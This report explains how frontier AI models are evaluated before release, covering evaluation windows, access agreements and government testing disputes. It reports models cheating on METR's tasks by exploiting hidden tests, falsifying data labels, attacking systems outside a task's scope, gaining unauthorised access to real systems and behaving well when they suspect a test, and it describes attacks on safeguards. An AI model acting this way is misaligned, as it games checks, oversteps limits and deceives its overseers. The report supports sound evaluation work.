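# What must be in place before a frontier AI model is evaluated

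## What a pre-release evaluation is and what it depends on

A pre-release evaluation is a set of tests run on a new AI model before its public release. The tests check frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current AI capability, for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm. The developer, the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it, does much of this testing itself. It may also use external evaluators, which are government institutes, nonprofits and other firms. No law requires developers to use external evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and even the EU's AI Act only recommends it.

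The evaluation window for external evaluators runs from their first working access to the model until their findings are due. It often lasts only days, which is too short to negotiate a contract, write a test suite and hire a virologist, so much of the evaluation depends on what is already in place when access begins.

### What the tests look for

Capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or carry out long tasks with little human control. Some are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, focusing on experiments that have gone wrong. When SecureBio ran it on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken it. Other tests have the model act as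 an agent, using tools and a computer to complete a task such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target system. The result then depends partly on the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model acts. Evaluators try to draw out the strongest performance a model can give, a process called elicitation, because a determined attacker would do the same.

Testers attack a model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors that its developer adds to stop misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found one attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI described the result in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

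The model's own tendencies are harder to test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues put four frontier models in the role of coding assistant inside an AI lab and confirmed no cases of sabotage of safety research. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its reasoning before it answers or acts, and OpenAI reports that 52% of them held moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

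Developers want all this before release because they can still act on a finding, by repairing a safeguard and testing again or by delaying the launch. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, to be its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its risk framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI strengthened its protections before launch.

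This reasoning best fits misuse by the public, since people cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the leading developers, points out that a model may pose a risk while it is still inside the company if it can deceive its testers or take unexpected actions, or if an adversary could steal its weights. An evaluation just before release comes late for those risks.

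### Benchmarks, evaluations and risk assessments

A public benchmark is a standard set of tasks that anyone can run on any model. Its scores are useful for comparing models, but they have two weaknesses as a measure of danger. First, the tasks or their answers may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks for each of its tests partly to catch this. Second, a score applies only to the conditions under which the model was tested. On a simulated network that UK AISI uses for cyber tests, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

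An evaluation starts from a claim, for instance that the model cannot complete a certain kind of attack even with strong elicitation, or that its safeguards withstand an expert. The evaluator then picks a harness, a budget and tests, which may well include benchmarks, to check that claim.

A risk assessment is broader still. OpenAI defines an assessment as a judgment about whether evidence supports a claim or a conclusion about risk, and the evidence may include documents and interviews as well as test results. Assessors have to work out who might attempt the harm, what stops them now, and how far the model would remove that obstacle, none of which can be read from a test score. Even a set of good scores doesn't certify that a system is safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, says the science is too young for independent evaluations to give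 confident assurance of safety.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own teams get the model first and can usually see most of how it works. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep the people who assess a model separate from those who build it, and some also separate the assessors from the executives who make the final decision.

Two institutes do most of the public-sector work discussed here. UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour, weak safeguards and effects on society. Its American counterpart, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given the American institute early access to its o3 model for tests of cyber and biological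 capability. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 added a classified US assessment of cyber capability, in which the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

The nonprofits tend to specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates how long a task an AI system can complete by itself, and uses that estimate to judge the risk that people lose control of such systems. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, and SecureBio tests whether models can help with biological weapons.

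Commercial firms also evaluate models. Irregular, a security company, tests offensive cyber capability and has published an assessment of GPT-5, which OpenAI cites in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The consulting firm Accenture joined them in September 2026, under an arrangement that gives its evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic.

### One evaluation from start to finish

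OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. Before the release, METR tested its skill at software and research tasks, and SecureBio tested its skill at biology.

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the evaluator and the developer. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. The next step is to define the assessment scope, meaning the model version, risks and claims that the evaluation will cover. METR focused more on Sol's capabilities than on its alignment because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control at present.

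OpenAI then delivered several versions of the model. A checkpoint is a version saved at a particular point in training, and it may differ from the one the public gets. METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" one, which is a reduced-safeguard model, meaning that some safeguards were removed so that evaluators could measure the underlying capability. This one had neither the outer filters nor the trained tendency to refuse. The choice of version can decide a result. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which the model must design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of DNA suppliers. The safeguarded version refused, while the railfree version set a new high score with a method that SecureBio considered inconvenient to carry out in practice. An evaluator with only the safeguarded version would not have learned what Sol can do once someone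 gets past the refusal.

During set-up, evaluators connect the model to their harness, check that the tools and scoring work, and apply the rules of engagement, which set out what the model may touch and when the test must stop. OpenAI gave METR a guide to running Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

METR and SecureBio then ran their tests. METR used its Time Horizon suite, which measures capability by how long a task would take a human if the model completes it half the time. SecureBio ran four knowledge tests and three sets of agent tasks, and its scientists questioned the railfree version by hand.

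When METR reviewed the transcripts, it found that Sol had cheated, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests; in another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, which is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

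METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The episode illustrates the difference between a score and a finding, though it is slightly uncomfortable that part of the deciding evidence came from the developer.

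Before release, an evaluator shows its preliminary findings to the developer, which may dispute them, act on them or ask for cuts. METR says that OpenAI reviewed its findings for confidential material and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. OpenAI decided to treat Sol as High capability, one level below Critical, in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and said it would continue testing during the limited release.

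Evaluators cannot always complete the stages in their natural order. METR's last step was to publish its account, which is dated the day of the release, but SecureBio tested Sol's biology safeguards only after the limited release. It found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

### Evaluation readiness

Evaluation readiness is the state in which everything an evaluation needs, except the model itself, exists before the model arrives, and the people involved have already tried it. "Everything" comes down to six preconditions:

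- an agreement between developer and evaluator
- a defined scope
- working access to the model and to information about it
- tested methods
- a secure test environment, with rules for the agents in it
- available people with the right skills

Access is one of the preconditions because accounts, permissions and a working connection can all be set up before the model is ready, and both sides can try them on an older model. Trying them matters as much as having them. If a harness has never run on the developer's interface, the evaluator may lose two days out of five. Time is not one of the six preconditions, but whether they are in place affects how much of it is wasted.

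UK AISI's own procedure comes close to the definition. It designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and even drafts the report of results, before it starts to connect the model. It leaves the final prompts and settings open because they depend on how the model responds. Some developers are warier of fixing plans in advance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often discover an experiment's limits only while running it. This is a reason to leave room for revision, but not a reason against trying the methods beforehand.

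Readiness is different from the quality of the finished evaluation, which is what people are most likely to confuse it with. METR had an agreement, access, an established test suite and experienced staff for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still could not produce a number it trusted. Conversely, an unprepared team might find a serious flaw by chance in an afternoon. The definition therefore can't assume that readiness usually makes evaluations better, because that has to be settled by evidence.

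The developer's readiness to release a model is also separate from readiness to evaluate it. Release depends on safeguards, internal decisions and the market, and a company can be ready to launch while its evaluators are still writing their tests. Readiness to evaluate a model also doesn't indicate whether the model is safe. A well-prepared evaluator may find that a model is dangerous even if an ill-prepared one found nothing wrong with it.

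An evaluator with an excellent test suite, proven on a dozen earlier models, is still not ready for a pre-release evaluation if it has no signed agreement with the developer. Without one, it has no way to receive a checkpoint, and it does not know which version it will get, which safeguards that version will have, or what it may publish. It could test the model on the day of public release, which would be useful but would not be a pre-release evaluation. Readiness therefore depends on both evaluator and developer, though the developer has more say over whether they achieve it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

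In September 2026, UK AISI had the staff, the methods and voluntary agreements with the major developers, but it did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, as a British official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

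On a literal reading of the definition, UK AISI was ready throughout, because it lacked only the model, the one thing the definition leaves out. Alternatively, an agreement that either side can set aside at a third party's request may not count as an agreement, in which case the institute was missing a precondition all along. Which reading is right depends on how much an agreement has to guarantee to count as one.

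## The time available before release

UK AISI had no time to evaluate Mythos 5.1 before its release. When evaluators do get time, it is usually between three days and three weeks, judging from the cases where the developer or evaluator has published the length. Often neither publishes it. For example, METR listed what OpenAI gave it to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how much time it had.

### How long the windows have been

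*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, has the fullest public list. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it but warns that anyone who needs verified figures should check the originals. METR's own posts confirm two of the entries: it got access to GPT-4.5 a week before release and to GPT-5 four weeks before.

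The table below adds three cases. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays the Financial Times's report on Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI gives the length of Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The table includes only a selection of published lengths.

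| Model and release | Evaluator | Published length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | miclchen, METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | miclchen |
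| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
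| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | none | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |

Some of these figures count days of access, while others count days of work. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had four weeks of access before release, but only 17 weekdays to produce preliminary results. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, which agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

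The table contains only thin evidence that evaluators are getting less time before release. METR's windows on OpenAI's models grew from 6 days in 2024 to three weeks in mid-2025, and the short windows of 2026 belong to other evaluators. The only evaluator and developer in the table whose windows shrank are UK AISI and Anthropic, over four evaluations, from about a week for Sonnet 4.5 and 8 days for Opus 4.5 to 3 working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1. CAISI had a week for both Opus models, so Anthropic gave two government institutes different amounts of time with Opus 4.6.

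### Why access overstates working time

Even a correct count of days overstates the time available for evaluation, most obviously because it includes weekends. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, of which six were weekdays.

Checkpoints also arrive late. METR received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview only on 3 September, and stopped testing both on 9 September. Sometimes a second checkpoint follows the first. Apollo received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. When a new version replaces an old one, the evaluator has to work out which results still hold and rerun some tests.

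Slow access can limit what an evaluator learns in a short window. Apollo had access to Astra for three days, but only two of them included high-throughput access, which lets an evaluator send many requests at once. High throughput matters most for detecting rare behaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of seeing no falsification would have been (1 − 0.0017)^100, or about 84%. With 1,000 runs, it would still have been 18%. Apollo also did 20,000 control runs of this task, which was one of six test environments. Even so, it did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the window was so short and partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

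Faults in the connection also take time. When UK AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute did not complete its agentic tests of how easily a monitor could catch Astra misbehaving, and said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI does not say whether the missing summaries contributed to these shortfalls.

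Some single runs take up much of the time available for testing. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then found that the build they had tested lacked some of the protections in the real product, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. An outside evaluator with three days would have used more than half of that time on this one target, even with the model running day and night.

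Finally, the developer needs time to read the findings and act on them. With GPT-5, six days passed between METR's preliminary results and the release. If the developer repairs something in that time, the evaluator should ideally test the repair, so the evaluation timetable needs to extend past the first report. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which this retest did not happen. UK AISI had successfully attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its other external testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration. Transformer does not say that a lack of time was the reason.

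### What fits into five days

The durations in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a full evaluation has five steps, which one team takes in order:

| Step | Full evaluation | 5-day window, unprepared | 5-day window, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding (accounts, permissions, briefing) | 3 days | 3 days | done before |
| Adapting the harness | 4 days | 2 days, unfinished | done before |
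| Runs | 5 days | none | 2 days |
| Transcript review | 4 days | none | 2 days |
| Writing and developer review | 4 days | none | 1 day |
| **Total** | **20 days** | **5 days** | **5 days** |

The full evaluation takes 20 business days, which is also the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. In a 5-day window, the prepared evaluator produces a finding, but the unprepared one runs out of time while still adapting its harness, before it has tested the model.

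But this finding rests on much less evidence than the full evaluation would give. The runs, review and writing should take 13 days, and the prepared evaluator has done them in five. It can make fewer attempts at each task, so it is more likely to miss rare behaviour, and it reads fewer transcripts, so it is more likely to miss cheating of the kind METR found in Sol. The writing can also be finished in a single day only if someone at the developer is ready to read the draft that afternoon.

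Each day of preparation still to be done when the window opens leaves one day less for the evaluation itself. Here the preparation takes 7 days. An unprepared evaluator would get one day of testing out of SecureBio's eight calendar days with GPT-5.5, even if its staff worked through the weekend, and none out of UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6. With 15 working days, it would have 8 days for work that needs 13, while a prepared evaluator could finish with two days to spare. Preparing in advance makes the largest proportional difference when the window is short.

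In practice, teams can overlap some of these steps. One person can read early transcripts while others are still running tests, and an engineer can adapt parts of the harness before the accounts work. This would shorten all the totals, but some steps must still happen in order, since the team can't run tests until it has access to the model.

Any task longer than the window must therefore be finished before the window opens. Tasks that must be done in sequence count as a single task. In the example, onboarding and adapting the harness each take no more than five days, but together they take seven, so an evaluator that checked them separately would wrongly conclude that it had time.

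Much of the work behind an evaluation takes longer than any window in the table. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. One of the biology tests it used on Astra, in which the model predicts how a virus and its bacterial host will evolve, draws on a laboratory experiment that ran for 30 days. Studies that measure how much a model helps human novices are even more demanding. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might run them periodically to gauge risk across many models, instead of repeating them for each release.

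Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they must rely on existing tools and usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. This sounds right for an evaluator starting from nothing, but much of the work they list is preparation that an evaluator could do earlier. Their argument rests mainly on reasoning and evaluators' complaints rather than on a comparison of the same evaluation run for two different lengths of time.

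The exception to this rule is a long task that needs the new model itself. In simulated cyber exercises, UK AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the scope of its task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and if it attacks only when that suspicion is correct, the result is much less worrying. UK AISI could not have known beforehand that it would need experiments to settle this question, and it was still running them when OpenAI released the model.

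### Why developers keep windows short

Release schedules are the most obvious reason an evaluator may not get twenty business days to test a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed 24 days later, on 24 July. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range 19 days after Astra. Twenty business days take four weeks, so an evaluator that insisted on that long for every model would still be testing one when the next came out, and a developer that waited for the evaluator would fall behind its own timetable.

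One response to short testing windows is to vary how much scrutiny each model gets. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can compare a new model with an older one within days, mostly through automated benchmarks, and that this is often enough when the improvement is small. Developers could then keep long windows for models that represent a large jump. They can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and keep testing while only trusted organisations have access. Staged release helps against misuse by the public, but less against the risks a model poses while it is still inside the company.

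Developers can also point out that their own assessments are quick. For a model close to a dangerous threshold, the Forum says an assessment usually takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the assessors receive the version to test, and longer if they find something that needs a closer look. Outsiders have reason to want longer, because a developer's assessors already have accounts, work on familiar systems, and may have followed the model's scores throughout its training. By the time they receive the version to test, they have already done the work that takes up the first seven days of the example.

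A better reason is that models keep changing until late in development. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version is too different from the released one. A longer window has to open earlier, so the evaluator gets more time but tests a version further from the finished product.

The usual approach is to test earlier checkpoints and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-4o, whose outside testers worked on successive versions from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch. METR tried another approach with GPT-5, also assessing whether modest further development could make the model dangerous. A late change to the model is less likely to overturn a conclusion that already allows for further development.

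How well early results apply to the released model depends on the test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may give a developer little information about an early model that has not yet been through fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how it responds. A capability score from a nearly finished checkpoint should be a fair guide to the released model, but a safeguard result is much less reliable because the developer may still be adjusting the filters in the last week, as the GPT-5.5 case illustrates. It would make sense to test capabilities early and keep the last days for safeguards.

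An early checkpoint is useful even if the evaluator has to throw away every score, because it gives both sides a rehearsal.

The last reason is staff time. Somebody at the developer has to set up access, answer questions, fix faults and read drafts, usually in the weeks when the company is busiest with the launch. A longer window takes up more of their time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and that both sides follow common standards to reduce the time spent negotiating terms. Preparation also helps, because onboarding takes up the developer's time as much as the evaluator's, and the developer can spare three days more easily in a quiet month than in the week before a release.

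## Agreements between developers and evaluators

Of the six preconditions, an agreement is the easiest to put in place well before an evaluation, because few of its terms depend on the model. A standing agreement covers future models as well as the current one. It may be a commercial contract or a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which records what both sides intend to do and is usually not legally enforceable.

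### What a standing agreement settles

| Subject | Settled once, before any model exists | Left to settle for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | What is confidential, for how long, and who may see it | Which facts about this model are confidential |
| Intellectual property | Who owns the tests, transcripts and results | Usually nothing |
| Publication | Who reviews a draft, on what grounds and by when | Review of the actual text |
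| Payment and conflicts of interest | Who pays for staff and model use, and what the evaluator must disclose | The budget |
| Liability | Who pays if a test damages someone else's system | Unusually dangerous tests |
| Notice | How far ahead the developer announces a release | The dates |
| Contacts | Who answers technical, legal and security questions | Cover for absences |

Without a standing agreement, the developer and evaluator have to negotiate all the terms in the middle column before the evaluator can get access to the model. Lawyers at both organisations have to do this, and the developer's lawyers may be busy with the launch. If an agreement already exists, only the terms in the right-hand column are left to negotiate, and two people could probably settle most of them in a call.

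*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators agree with developers on their access to systems, information and staff before a review begins. One reason is that a developer might otherwise restrict access partway through, when the evaluator wants to follow up a worrying result. According to the paper, nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need. A sensible agreement would therefore also specify how the evaluator can request more access and who must respond.

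The wording of these agreements matters most for publication. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one of them, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information includes the evaluator's work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of "Non-Public Models", meaning any version that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date.

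Under this definition, results from a reduced-safeguard version would stay confidential indefinitely unless OpenAI agreed otherwise, because that version never goes on general release, even after the final checkpoint launches. SecureBio did publish what the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol could do, so evaluators can get permission, but an evaluator that signed this clause would have to ask every time.

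OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, although the excerpt does not limit its approval to those two grounds. SecureBio lets developers flag confidential business information in a draft but says they have no authority to redact results to hide poor performance. Both statements can be true only if the developer uses its right of approval narrowly. An evaluator could remove the doubt with a contract that lists the permitted grounds for withholding approval and sets a deadline after which silence counts as approval.

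Terms also differ between contracts. In another of OpenAI's excerpts, information stops being confidential two years after disclosure unless it is a trade secret. Some evaluators keep ownership of their work product, while in other cases OpenAI owns it and licenses it back for non-commercial use. If OpenAI would own any new test an evaluator writes, the evaluator may not be free to sell that test to a competitor of OpenAI, so it is better off bringing tests it already owns.

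Evaluators also need to keep their tests confidential. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can in principle record every question an evaluator sends, and could then train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access has concentrated on developers' security and overlooked this problem. SecureBio bars firms from training on its tests, withholds the solutions, and reports only summary scores so that developers can't optimise for particular tasks. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", which means it keeps no record of the evaluator's queries. Both sides need to agree on these protections before the first query, because a test can't be made confidential again once the developer has seen it.

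OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and some decline it. It says that no payment depends on the results. SecureBio has the same rule. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no funding for other assessments, and discloses which applies. These rules address the most obvious conflict of interest, which is being paid more for favorable results, but evaluators may still be influenced by wanting future contracts.

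Liability has become a more practical matter since AI agents started to leave their test environments. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. If an evaluator's test ends that way, someone has to pay for the damage, and it is much harder to agree on who pays afterwards. Evaluators also want a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will sue them or cut off their access for testing in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would limit that protection to evaluators who follow established good practice, so that it does not excuse carelessness. OpenAI's published excerpts cover confidentiality and publication but not liability.

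Advance notice of a release helps evaluators even when the evaluation window is short. An evaluator with three days of access and three weeks' notice can reserve computers, cancel staff holidays and rehearse on an older model before access begins.

### The AEF-1 standard

Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set a common minimum standard with *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues, version 1, 4 December 2025). Transluce's launch announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest.

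Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what the standard requires in the way of access, resources and autonomy. SecureBio, which helped to develop it, groups its own commitments under five headings:

- Access and resources: the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals. It also has enough computing power for exploratory tests and enough time for a thorough assessment.
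- Conflicts of interest: the evaluator keeps them to a minimum. SecureBio discloses its funding and lets no developer control its research.
- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- Transparent methods and results: readers learn enough about the tests to interpret the scores. SecureBio reports which versions it received and for how long, and how any shortfall may have affected its judgment.
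- Sensitive information: the evaluator withholds material that is dangerous or legally protected. SecureBio says whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

OpenAI's excerpt, by comparison, requires the developer's written approval of the evaluator's text, so the evaluator does not fully control how it presents its results, at least on paper. OpenAI might answer that it uses this right only to protect secrets and correct errors. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports that, since METR changed no conclusions after the review. An outside reader would still prefer a contract that limited the right to those two purposes.

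Whether evaluators had enough time is harder to judge. Three days with GPT-6 Astra was probably too short for Apollo Research to assess it thoroughly. But Apollo reported the shortfall and its effect, so readers know how much to rely on the result.

AEF-1 helps with preparation mainly by reducing argument over terms. An evaluator can ask for a published minimum instead of defending each request, and a developer knows that other evaluators will ask for the same. However, AEF-1 is a standard that evaluators adopt, and it cannot oblige a developer to grant anything. If a developer refuses one of the conditions, the evaluator must either turn down the work or openly accept worse terms. Many would probably accept, because otherwise they could not test the model at all.

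Adan and colleagues identify another limit. AEF-1 is used to judge a particular evaluation, and it assumes the evaluator has enough access for its work to be worth judging. They ask whether the same evaluator could repeat that work on the next model without anyone's permission. For government institutes, securing this continued access has turned out to be the more pressing problem.

### The American agreements

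The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The announcement does not specify how long before release. The institute would also give the companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart.

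The institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its new leadership renegotiated the agreements. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

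The 2026 agreements settle several matters that would be slow to arrange for a single model. They support testing in classified environments, which require cleared staff and approved buildings. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, so an agency that needs a nuclear or biological specialist for a week can borrow one under existing terms. These evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials concerned with AI and national security that included people from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. Developers also "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards.

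The agreements remain voluntary. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have provided it. CAISI's name may also have changed. NIST's announcements in May use the older name, but a UK AISI post from October 2026 refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence".

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for another route, a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. The order said this process would not become a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Thirty days is about 21 working days, longer than almost any window external evaluators have had. If a model is ready to share with the government that early, it is technically ready to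 share with other evaluators too.

Within weeks, it became less clear that developers' cooperation was voluntary. About ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive, and Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

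Quartz (2026) describes the result as a government-curated list of permitted users. A White House official told Quartz that the administration does not approve releases and that decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Both could be accurate if a company is formally free to refuse but has good reason not to. Anthropic had just seen how a directive could affect its business. In response to that directive, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

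The framework, which arrived in August, covers tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and a White House official said the administration had completed it by the deadline in the order, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials on 4 August to review what it called the current draft, so the text may not have been quite final. The process applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

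The White House does not plan to publish the details of the framework. Participating companies have read it and can prepare, but outside evaluators can't tell which cyber tests the government will already have run, or whether their own would duplicate them. Secrecy is easy to justify for tests that would show attackers what to try, but harder to justify for terms such as notice periods and who sees the results.

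### The dispute over British access

UK AISI's arrangements with developers are also voluntary. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without giving it to the institute before launch. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model for testing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch.

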